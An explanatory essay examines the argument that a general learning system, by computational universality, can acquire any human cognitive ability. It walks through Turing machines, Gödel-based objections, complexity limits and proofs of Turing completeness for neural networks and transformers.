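# Computational universality and whether a general learner can match any human cognitive ability

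## What is the universality argument?

According to the universality argument, a sufficiently general learning system can acquire any ability the human mind has, because a single machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory. This would include abilities such as recognising faces or parsing sentences, which seem to depend on special-purpose machinery in the brain. The British mathematician Alan Turing described such a universal machine in 1936 and had published most of the argument's parts by 1951. The argument bears on an old dispute in psychology over how much of the mind is innate and specialised, and on a newer one over whether there are abilities that AI systems cannot acquire by general learning methods.

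### Programs and Turing machines

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the idea through human "computers", clerks who calculated by following a book of rules and had no authority to depart from it. An electronic computer holds the book of rules in its memory, as numbers. One of Turing's sample instructions, 6809430217, makes the machine add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in position 4302. The final 17 is the code for that operation. Other instructions make the machine jump to a different place in the list, sometimes only if a certain position holds a zero. These jumps allow a short list to do a long job, because the machine can repeat the same few instructions until some condition holds.

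A Turing machine is about the simplest device that can follow a program. It has a tape of squares, each holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a rule specifies what the machine writes on the square, which way the head moves, and which state comes next. The table of these rules is the machine's program.

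De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, gives a table that adds two numbers. A row of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, so a single 1 means zero, and a 0 separates the two numbers. With letters for the states, the rules are:

- State A: on a 1, write 0, move right and go to state B.
- State B: on a 1, move right and stay in B. On a 0, write 1, move left and go to state C.
- State C: on a 1, move left and stay in C. On a 0, move right and go to state D.
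- State D: on a 1, write 0, move right and halt.

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts in state A on the leftmost square of the tape 11011.

| Step | State | Tape before the step | Square scanned | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 11011 | first, a 1 | writes 0, moves right, goes to B |
| 2 | B | 01011 | second, a 1 | moves right |
| 3 | B | 01011 | third, a 0 | writes 1, moves left, goes to C |
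| 4 | C | 01111 | second, a 1 | moves left |
| 5 | C | 01111 | first, a 0 | moves right, goes to D |
| 6 | D | 01111 | second, a 1 | writes 0, moves right, halts |

The machine has filled the gap between the two rows of ones and erased the two extra ones, so the tape now reads 00111. Three ones stand for 2, which is the right answer. The same four states will add numbers of any size.

### The universal machine

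So far each task needs its own machine. Turing (1936) removed that need in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, as a step towards proving that no mechanical procedure can decide which logical formulas are provable. Turing first showed how to write a machine's whole table of rules as one number. Turing's first example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, becomes a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. Those ten digits encode the machine's first rule. The 31 stands for state one, 3 for a blank square, 32 for printing a 0, 5 for a move to the right, 311 for state two, and 7 for the end of the rule.

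A description of this kind is a row of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. The universal machine starts with another machine's description on its own tape, and further along it keeps a record of that machine's state, tape and head position. To imitate one step, it looks up the state and scanned symbol in the record, finds the matching rule in the description, and updates the record as the rule prescribes. It then repeats the process for the next step. Its own rules stay the same whichever machine it imitates. Computer scientists call a system Turing complete if it can carry out every computation a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and memory.

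Modern computers work on this principle, which is why the same laptop can play chess and do the accounts. Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC Radio, said that a digital computer will not replace a bulldozer or a telescope, but it will replace any rival machine that takes in data and prints out results. He also made a point that is important for brains, that imitating a more complicated machine takes a larger computer, with more storage, but not a more complicated one. The extra complication all goes into the program, which somebody or something has to supply.

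### What machines can compute, and how fast

The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently in the mid-1930s, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite set of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, to reach a result in finitely many steps.

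Since "effective" is an informal notion, a proof of the thesis would have to start from some other unproved account of what the word means. Turing admitted that the arguments for the thesis ultimately appeal to intuition, but they are good arguments. Logicians have tried to define the notion exactly in many ways, some very different from Turing's machine, and every definition has produced the same class of functions. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that this agreement cannot rule out a systematic error common to all the definitions. Turing's main argument avoids the objection because it starts from what the clerk can do. A clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares at a glance, and pass through only finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation. A machine can reproduce all of this, so it can do the clerk's work.

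Almost everyone in the field accepts the Church–Turing thesis, but it concerns what a person can work out by rote. The claim that a Turing machine could simulate a whole brain is separate and depends on the laws of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arguments of the 1930s do not support it. People who cite the thesis as proof that the mind is computable still need to establish this second claim.

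The thesis is also silent about time. A function counts as computable even if the computation would outlast the sun, or would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. What matters in practice is how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of n, such as n³, bounds it. It is exponential if n sits in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. One textbook method for checking whether a logical formula is always true lists every combination of true and false for its variables, so n variables need 2ⁿ rows. At a billion steps a second, the two kinds of growth compare like this:

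| n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 50 | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps with the right-hand column. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast can solve problems ten times as large if they take n³ steps, but if they take 2ⁿ steps, it can only go from n = 50 to about n = 60. For this reason, computer scientists call a problem tractable when the resources needed to solve it grow no faster than a polynomial in n.

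### The argument step by step

A cognitive module is a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of task. A mechanism that only recognises faces would be an example. Modules may be innate or learned, though the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose theory made the term standard, thought they were largely innate. A general learner is a system that acquires its abilities from data or reward, using a learning procedure that is not specific to any one task. The usual example today is an artificial neural network, a web of simple units with adjustable connections, because much the same procedure adjusts the connections for photographs, chess games or text.

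With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Every human cognitive ability is computable. For each one, some program gives the outputs a person would give.
2. A universal machine can run that program.
3. A general learner running on such a machine can acquire the program.
4. So a general learner can match any cognitive module.

Turing's 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, already makes the first half of the argument, that if brains are a sort of machine, a digital computer with the right program will behave like a brain. The talk also lists the assumptions that a critic could fairly attack. One is that calculation could in principle predict what a brain will do, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied because of quantum mechanics. Others are that the computer has enough speed and storage. Turing thought existing computers might already be fast enough, but that the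 storage needed was at least a hundred times that of the Manchester computer.

Step 1 later became the founding conjecture of artificial intelligence. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) quotes the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name. Its four signatories conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Rapaport himself defends a more cautious claim, that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI could not match human cognition, though he doesn't claim that the job will be easy. That seems right, but the lack of a known obstacle doesn't establish step 1, and it has no bearing on whether a learner would ever find the program.

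Step 3, which introduces learning, also goes back to Turing. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine" which education organises, and described training simple machines of this type with rewards and punishments. The fifth section of his 1950 paper argues that digital computers are universal, and the last proposes writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. The full argument still has prominent supporters. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, held in a December 2025 dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data (reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

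### Three readings of "can"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "can" in steps 3 and 4, which people use in at least three senses.

On the weakest reading, a suitable program exists, and some setting of the learner's parameters would produce the ability. Researchers use the term expressivity for the range of functions a system could compute under some setting of its parameters. A learner can be expressive enough for an ability and still be far from having it. Turing compared programming a brain to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. Knowing that books can hold most kinds of knowledge is only some comfort to a writer who is short of paper and, worse, has no idea what to write.

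A stronger reading, called learnability, is that learning would find the program. Turing's case for the child machine rests on this reading. He thought writing the adult program by hand was possible but very slow. At his rate of a thousand digits a day, about sixty people might finish it in fifty years if they discarded nothing. Education might be quicker, and he described it as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. His toy example of a search is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 finds the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try.

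Whether such a search succeeds depends on how common the solutions are. Turing guessed, without giving evidence, that satisfactory behaviours are very numerous, in which case even random trials might work. If they are rare, the search time again grows exponentially with the length of the program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, so a blind search for one particular program of 100 digits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, could take the 40 trillion years in the table above. To find anything as large as a human ability, a learner needs hints about where to look.

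The strongest reading adds that learning would find the program with a practical amount of data, time and energy. Turing also saw part of this problem. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in a language as well, which would reduce the number of rewards and punishments it needed.

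Turing's plan also assumed that the child machine could start out mostly blank. He pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be easy to program. People who believe in innate modules think the notebook starts with many pages already full. Even if they are right, that would not refute the weakest reading of the argument, because a program for the full notebook would still exist. But the learner would have more to learn, unless the designers built in what evolution wrote into the brain.

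The conclusion in step 4 is ambiguous in a similar way. It could mean that a learner can do a module's task as well as people do, by any method and with any amount of resources. Or it could mean that the learner can do this using about as much data, time and energy as people do. A system that recognises faces as well as a person does, but after seeing a thousand times as many, matches the module only in the first sense.

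Each part of the argument therefore needs its own test:

| What is at stake | The question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Step 1: human abilities are computable | Is everything the human mind does computable? |
| Step 2: real learning systems can run the program | Can a neural network compute anything a computer can? |
| Step 3: learning would find the program | Can a general learner find the right program? |
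| Step 3: the cost would be affordable | Is learning a human mind from examples intractable? What does generality cost in data, energy and computing? |
| Step 4: general learners match modules | Is the human brain a set of modules or one general learner? Are human beings themselves general? Have general learners matched abilities thought to need modules? |

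## Is everything the human mind does computable?

Step 1 of the argument is that for every human ability, some program gives the outputs a person would give. This would be false if people could do one of the well-defined tasks that no program can do. The best-known of these is the halting problem, which asks for a program H that correctly reports, for any program and input, whether the program would eventually stop or run forever. If H existed, somebody could write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

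### The argument from physics

The Church–Turing thesis covers only what a clerk can work out by rote. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist Deutsch (1985) proposed a stronger principle about physical objects, now usually called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, including anything on which one could do an experiment. "Perfectly" means that no one could tell the system and the computer apart, even statistically, by setting them up in corresponding ways and taking corresponding measurements. "Finite means" rules out a machine that does an infinite amount in one step or follows an infinitely long rule.

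Turing's machine does not meet this standard. In classical physics, quantities such as position vary continuously, so even a pendulum has more possible states than a Turing machine has possible inputs, and the machine can only approximate it. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, and showed that it could perfectly simulate any system whose states can be described by a finite list. This computer can do some things that a Turing machine can't, such as producing truly random numbers. But it computes exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine, so it couldn't solve the halting problem either.

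The inference from this principle to the mind is short. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set it out, before rejecting it, roughly as follows:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. The laws of physics govern how it changes over time.
3. A universal quantum computer can simulate any such system as precisely as one likes, so it can simulate the brain.

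If this is right, step 1 is true, because a simulated brain with suitable inputs would give a person's outputs. But step 1 doesn't require this, because a program can match a human ability without simulating neurons, as chess programs do.

People who think the mind has a non-physical part will reject the first or second premise. The third is an empirical conjecture about physics, as Deutsch made clear. Calculators work because the laws of physics happen to allow devices that add. Other laws might have allowed a device that solves the halting problem. The basic rules of quantum theory alone don't exclude such a device, since one can write down a process that obeys them and has the answers to the halting problem built in. This doesn't show that any such process exists in nature.

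No experiment can test the principle directly, because infinitely many programs might simulate any apparent counterexample, and nobody could try them all. Deutsch compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which physicists would give up only if a theory that had passed its own tests contradicted it. He concluded that the question must stay open until physicists know more, though what they know so far seems to support the principle. His main evidence comes from black hole physics, which suggests that a region with a given surface area can have only finitely many distinguishable states. For a sphere big enough to hold a human head, the limit is about 10⁶⁸ bits.

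Finiteness would make step 1 almost trivially true. Any function with a finite list of possible inputs is computable, because a program can contain a table of all the answers. (The halting problem has no such table because the list of programs is endless.) A person can take in only a finite amount in a lifetime, so in principle a table could cover every situation the person might meet. But the table would be far too large to build. With an alphabet of 30 symbols there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. It therefore matters much more whether human abilities have compact programs. The brain is some evidence that they do, since it produces those abilities without such a table and is small enough to fit inside a skull.

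### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The most famous argument against step 1 comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this that minds are not machines:

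1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. These work like axioms and rules, so the machine can produce exactly what some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a "Gödel sentence", which in effect states that it has no proof in the system.
3. A proof of the sentence would make it false, and the system would have contradicted itself. So the sentence has no proof. That is just what it states, so it is true, and a person can see this.
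4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't.
5. The same is true of every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An obvious response is to add the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms. Lucas answered that this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever must follow some finite rule, and a person who knows the rule can construct a sentence that the machine can't prove. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who wins this way beats only one machine, and that other machines might be cleverer. Lucas replied that one such sentence is enough to show that a machine isn't the same as the mind, and that he could find one for any machine his opponent chose.

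The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave a new version in 1994. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* summarises it as a proof by contradiction. Suppose some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning it never leads to a false conclusion, so F must be sound too. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, must also be sound. I can then conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, even though it contains everything I used to reach that conclusion. Penrose infers that no formal system captures all my powers of reasoning.

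Most experts think these arguments fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the standard reply dates to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. Gödel's theorem establishes only that *if* a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove that conditional too. To do better than the machine, a person would have to know that the system is consistent, and it is very implausible that people can always tell. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if people are consistent machines, they should be unable to prove their own Gödel sentences, and nobody has shown that they can.

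Lucas thought that people do know they are consistent, apart from occasional mistakes. A truly inconsistent machine would assert anything, because anything follows from a contradiction, whereas people drop a contradiction when they notice it. He also argued that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But having to assume something doesn't make it true, and contradictions can stay hidden. Lucas himself gave the example of naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent.

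Penrose's version has the same weakness, because it needs people to know that their reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, whose error went unnoticed until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that only their "unassailable" conclusions count. McDermott reasonably found this too vague, since a mathematician in 1885 would have had trouble telling which conclusions were unassailable.

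Step 3 of Lucas's argument also has a practical problem, because writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires knowing the system's axioms and rules. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person may well be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one. That person could see the truth of simple systems' Gödel sentences but never of their own. Gödel drew a more careful conclusion than Lucas, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He believed the first, but accepted that his theorems didn't prove it.

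Even if Lucas were right, his objection would weaken the universality argument only slightly. He accepted that a machine could reproduce any particular piece of mental behaviour, often better than a person, and denied only that one machine could reproduce every piece. His objection would not affect the abilities that the universality argument is mostly about, such as recognising faces and parsing sentences. He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated artefact might one day answer Gödel questions correctly, though he said it would then no longer count as a machine.

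Penrose's conclusion would matter more, because he thinks the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate. He places this physics in quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Deutsch showed that a quantum computer computes the same functions as a Turing machine, so ordinary quantum computation would not be enough and Penrose needs new laws of physics. If he had found them, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle would be false. But he expects such laws mainly because of the Gödel argument, and critics have also doubted the biology. Stanley Klein, for example, objected that the brain is too warm for quantum effects to have much influence on how neurons fire.

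### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith give a different argument that machines will never have general intelligence. They argue that nobody can get the equations needed to compute the brain's behaviour, though they agree that the brain is physical and don't claim that its behaviour would be uncomputable for someone who had those equations. Simulating a brain from physics would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and how they interact, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They think learning from data can't overcome this problem, because human intelligence and the world it deals with are both non-ergodic.

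A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in a single run equals the average over all possible runs. If the two differ, or a single run never settles on an average, the process is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two numbers is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets each result about equally often, and 1.5 × 0.6 is only 0.9. That is a loss of 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. For players who start with 100, the two averages soon separate:

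| Rounds played | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a typical player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 10 | 163 | 59 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players have more than they started with, and a few enormous fortunes keep the average high. Someone who judged the gamble by that average would badly misjudge what is likely to happen to them.

A machine learning system adjusts itself to make few errors on its training examples. Low training error reliably predicts later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human behaviour, because people keep changing their aims and contexts. A learner could therefore do very well in training and still fail afterwards. They accept the theorems showing that neural networks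 can represent a very wide range of functions, but argue that these don't show that a network could learn the right one for human behaviour. They also consider high benchmark scores poor evidence of general ability.

But a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average over all possible runs is 50% heads, but each run settles near 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after a dozen tosses, almost anyone could tell which coin it was and predict the rest fairly well. The gamble is similar. Wealth swings wildly, but the multipliers follow a fixed rule that a learner could pick up from a few dozen rounds.

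Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns of this kind. The argument depends on that claim, which looks too strong for human behaviour. They themselves grant that language models have captured mostly correct syntax, so at least one part of human behaviour has patterns that a machine can learn. When conditions change, a learner loses its guarantee of success, but it can still succeed if something it learned still holds.

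Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic events without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But a person also has only a limited past to learn from and faces the same changing world. If the brain is a physical system and can cope with that world, the changes alone can't make coping impossible for a machine. Landgrebe and Smith also object that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow just one possible course of events and wouldn't forecast an open environment. A person can't forecast an open environment either, so a machine could match a person without doing so.

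Their argument therefore also needs the premise that only a copy of the brain would do. Rapaport (2023) identified this premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the first edition of their book, which argued that emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software was the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. Rapaport replied that AI needs to produce similar results, not to reproduce the brain, and that partial models are often enough for that. A balloonist, for example, doesn't have to track the atoms of gas in the balloon. The book also claimed that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that only mathematical proof can give. Human drivers don't meet that standard, and Rapaport suggested that a fairer test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total.

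Rapaport also distinguished two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, or that no method ever could. The book asserted the second but mostly gave evidence for the first. It compared its conclusion to the halting problem, which has been proved unsolvable, but offered no proof of its own. To argue that no revolution in mathematics would come, it relied on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport compared this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though rockets can get there.

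This is a good reply to the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show that a learner will find a partial model that is good enough. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith emphasize that difficulty more, and say that simulation may be possible in principle even though the necessary models can't be obtained in practice. This version of their objection applies mostly to step 3 of the universality argument, which is about finding the program, and doesn't refute step 1.

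A proof like the one for the halting problem would refute step 1 if it applied to something people can actually do. In his earlier defence of AI, Rapaport pointed out that "cognition" is too vague for such a proof, so a critic would first have to define some part of it exactly. The same vagueness also prevents supporters from proving step 1 in general. They can only argue for it one ability at a time, by writing a program or training a system and comparing its outputs with people's.

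### Performance and experience

Such comparisons test only performance, so they can't settle whether a system that matches a person's outputs also has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whom Rapaport quotes, saw no obstacle in principle to human-level AI, "possibly excepting phenomenal consciousness", the philosophers' term for such experience.

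The puzzle is much older than computers. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor who walked in would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain might have the same trouble, and new physics may not help. The philosopher David Chalmers asked of Penrose's theory why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness any more than computation does. The universality argument can leave this question open, because step 1 is only about outputs.

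## Can a neural network compute anything a computer can?

Step 2 of the argument, that a universal machine can run the program for any human ability, is true of ordinary computers. But today's general learners are neural networks, which store what they learn as weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, rather than as a list of instructions. So the argument applies to them only if a network with the right weights can compute anything a program can. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this claim, mostly for networks that differ from real ones in important ways.

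### Approximating any function

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, σ. A common choice of σ leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. In a simple network, the inputs x feed one layer of k such units, and the output is a weighted sum of what the units produce:

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

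Here A and b hold the weights and constants of the units, and C holds the weights of the final sum.

The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989, is about networks of this form. In Landgrebe and Smith's version, σ can be any continuous function except a polynomial. For any continuous function f on a bounded region and any margin of error, however small, there is a number of units k and a set of weights that keep g(x) within that margin of f(x) everywhere in the region.

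For example, a network with ten units can compute a good approximation of the square of a number between 0 and 1 if one unit switches on at 0, the next at 0.1, and so on up to 0.9. Each unit bends the graph upwards a little, so the output is a chain of ten straight segments that meets the true curve at every multiple of 0.1. The largest error is 0.0025, and doubling the number of units cuts it to a quarter. Beyond 1, however, the last segment continues in a straight line, so at x = 10 the network outputs 18.1 instead of 100.

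The theorem therefore doesn't give a network a method that works for every number, as a program for squaring has. It covers only a fixed function with a fixed number of inputs, and it sets no limit on k. With each input divided into ten steps, as in the example, a function of 20 inputs has 10²⁰ cells to cover, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs. The theorem also doesn't answer Landgrebe and Smith's objection that training might never find the weights.

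### A table of every conversation

Any finite task is computable because a table can list its answers, so it can be easy to prove that a program for a task exists. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by the philosopher Block, describes a machine that uses such a table to hold an hour's typed conversation. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are all sensible. They might use the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

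This table, too, would be far too large to build. To cover conversations of just 1,000 characters, which take a few minutes to type, it would need about 10¹⁴³¹ entries (27¹⁰⁰⁰, for 26 letters and a space). Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of these made sense, about 10⁴³¹ would remain.

Block used his lookup-table machine to show that sensible behaviour doesn't prove intelligence. The programmers supplied all the cleverness in its conversation, and the machine itself has "the intelligence of a toaster". A big enough neural network could store the same table, so some setting of its weights would produce a perfect conversation. The weakest reading of the universality argument establishes only that such a setting exists, which is no evidence that a network of any practical size could hold that conversation.

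*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) uses a lookup table to argue against Penrose. People judge each other to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, at most 10²⁰ bits on a generous estimate. A finite table could cover every exchange of that length, so computability theory can't show that a machine must fail the same test. Penrose had answered that such a machine would be right only by luck. Aaronson found this unsatisfying because it stops testing what the machine does and appeals instead to what happens inside it.

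Aaronson thought Penrose would do better to argue that any program that passes needs time, memory or length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that nothing much more efficient than the table is possible. If so, no computer that fits in the observable universe could simulate a person. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this, and in 2011 saw little hope of proving it even if it were true. He also mentioned the mathematician Gil Kalai's variant, in which an efficient program exists but finding it would take exponential resources. In that case, step 2 would still hold but step 3 would be hopeless. Either way, someone who thinks machines can never match human conversation has to make a claim about the resources required.

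### Networks with a loop

A program can handle inputs of any length because it can repeat its instructions. A network needs a loop to do the same. Recurrent networks have one because they feed their state back in as input at the next step. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network, with a fixed number of units, can simulate any Turing machine.

A simplified version of the method stores the tape in the digits of a number. Suppose the symbols to the left of the head are 3, 7 and 2, starting with the nearest. The network stores them as 0.372. To put a 5 next to the head, it divides by ten and adds 0.5, which gives 0.5372. To remove the 5, it multiplies by ten and drops the whole-number part. A second number stores the symbols to the right of the head in the same way, so two numbers can hold a tape of any length.

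But a tape of a million symbols needs numbers that are exact to about a million digits, while a standard computer number has about 16. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini raise this objection to many such proofs in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), and add that the proofs ignore whether a network could learn such weights from data. A 2021 proof by Stephen Chung and Siegelmann needs only limited precision, but the network's state has to grow as it runs.

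Today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position collect information from other positions. The network then predicts the next token. The surrounding software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, which gives the transformer its loop.

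Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine by using its text as the tape. Each new token records one step of the machine, including its state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To work out the next step, the transformer uses attention to combine all the past moves and find where the head is, then to look up the last symbol written on that square.

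### One pass or many steps

Without the loop, a transformer is much weaker. In a single pass it can do many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence, however long the text is.

Keeping track of swaps shows why this matters. Five cups in a row contain the balls A, B, C, D and E, and somebody keeps swapping the contents of two cups:

| Swap | Contents of the cups afterwards |
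|---|---|
| start | ABCDE |
| cups 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| cups 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| cups 1 and 4 | DCABE |
| cups 3 and 5 | DCEBA |
| cups 2 and 4 | DBECA |

The order of the swaps matters. Doing the first two in reverse order gives CABDE instead of BCADE, so counting how often each cup was involved isn't enough. A parallel shortcut is to merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds of merging, and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

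William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer answering in one pass can do no more than a parallel circuit whose depth stays fixed as its inputs get longer. The proof allows the precision of the transformer's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Complexity theorists believe that no such circuit can handle sequences of swaps of every length unless it becomes impractically large. If they are right, any given transformer will fail on long enough sequences when it has to answer in one pass.

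Writing out the intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, removes this limit. The model writes down the contents of the cups after every swap, as in the table. Each new line depends only on the line before and one more swap, so a fixed number of layers can easily compute it. A person who would lose track of the swaps in their head can also keep track by writing down each step.

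Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that transformers with a chain of thought can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time, according to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The chain of thought makes the model slower, because a thousand swaps need a thousand written lines and the model has to run at least once for each line.

### One network or a family of networks

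*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) infers from the proof by Pérez and colleagues that there is no fundamental reason why transformers couldn't keep track of changing values correctly. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that such inferences go too far, because most proofs of this kind don't describe a single network. The proofs assume that longer inputs come with more precise numbers or a larger context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. They therefore describe a family of ever larger networks, each of which handles inputs up to a certain length, whereas a real model has a fixed window and fixed precision.

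*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) credits Qian Li and Yuyi Wang with the first proof that transformers with constant precision can compute anything a computer can. But the transformer's context window still has to grow with the amount of memory the task needs.

When a text outgrows a fixed window, the surrounding software has to decide what the model sees next. Cui and colleagues proved that this choice can matter more than the model:

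- If the software replaces old text with a short summary, the whole system has only a fixed amount of memory. It can't check whether a string of arbitrary length reads the same backwards, or whether a sum of two arbitrarily long binary numbers is right.
- If the window slides along the text while the model adds one token to the end at each step, the system is as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input.
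- If the model can read and write an unlimited outside memory, the system can be Turing complete.

If the software can also run Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the model is like.

These limits are less damaging than they sound. A laptop also has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking it isn't Turing complete either. People call it universal because it can run any program that fits in its memory, and because they can add more storage. Cui and colleagues show that a language model similarly needs a good way to use storage outside its context window.

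### Real models as universal machines

In the proofs so far, the mathematician chooses the weights. Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, instead asked whether an existing model could act as a universal computer with its weights unchanged. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory and had it simulate a very small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two symbols.

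Each state has its own prompt. In state A, for example, the machine moves right whatever it reads, and goes to state B if it reads a 0 but stays in A if it reads a 1. The software fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts into it the symbol the head is reading. The model outputs a line of text giving the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next prompt. Simple pattern-matching code then stores these in memory. There are only 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could check that the model handled them all correctly.

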